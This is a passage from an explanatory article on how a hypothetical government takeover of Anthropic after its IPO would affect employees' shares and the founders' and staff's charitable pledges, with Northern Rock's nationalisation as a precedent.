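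If AI did much of the research, staff would lose most of this power just when they needed their shares to support them if they lost their jobs.

Selling early is the obvious protection against these risks, but it has been expensive so far. Anthropic employees who sold in April received about a fifth of the December price. Limits on earlier sales also kept employees from diversifying. Someone who sold the maximum 20% in 2025 still held 80% of their shares in the company that paid their salary.

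The founders do not seem to be rushing to sell their shares. Dario Amodei sold about 3.4 million shares at the offering for $280 million, about 1.4% of what he held directly and through trusts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. The size of the sale is little evidence of how he rates the risk of a takeover, because a large sale by the chief executive would have alarmed buyers and the founders agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year.

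### Shares promised to charity

Much of the loss from a takeover of Anthropic would fall on charities. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and that share was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Their whole holding was therefore worth about $140 billion. If the government paid half that, the loss would be $70 billion. Charities would bear $56 billion of the loss if the founders still gave 80%. They would bear all of it if the founders first set aside the $28 billion they had planned to keep, which they could do because the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

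Employees have pledged shares worth perhaps $23 billion, and Anthropic has promised to add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which cites estimates by TechCrunch. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. A takeover would put these matching shares especially at risk. Suppose a long-serving employee has pledged one share worth $100, so that a charity expects $400. If the government paid $50 a share and cancelled the match, the charity would receive $50, or 88% less than it expected. The charity would bear the whole loss, since the employee had already planned to give the share away.

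Many employees cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If a takeover came before then, a charity that had only been promised shares might have no claim to compensation, while one that already owned them could claim it like any other shareholder. Some charities are already preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a supply chain for the cheap phones that recipients need.

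Officials who controlled Anthropic would also control the 847 million shares in its Public Benefit Fund and could decide who benefited. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate nonprofit, so it could demand payment for its stake if the government took OpenAI.

Northern Rock is also a precedent for treating charities better than employees. A charity, the Northern Rock Foundation, held shares that entitled it to 5% of the bank's yearly profits, and the *Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* (2008) took these "foundation shares" along with the ordinary ones. The government promised the charity at least £15 million a year for the next three years, while the bank's employees got nothing for their shares. Politicians who would never compensate AI millionaires might make a similar exception for the millionaires' chosen charities.
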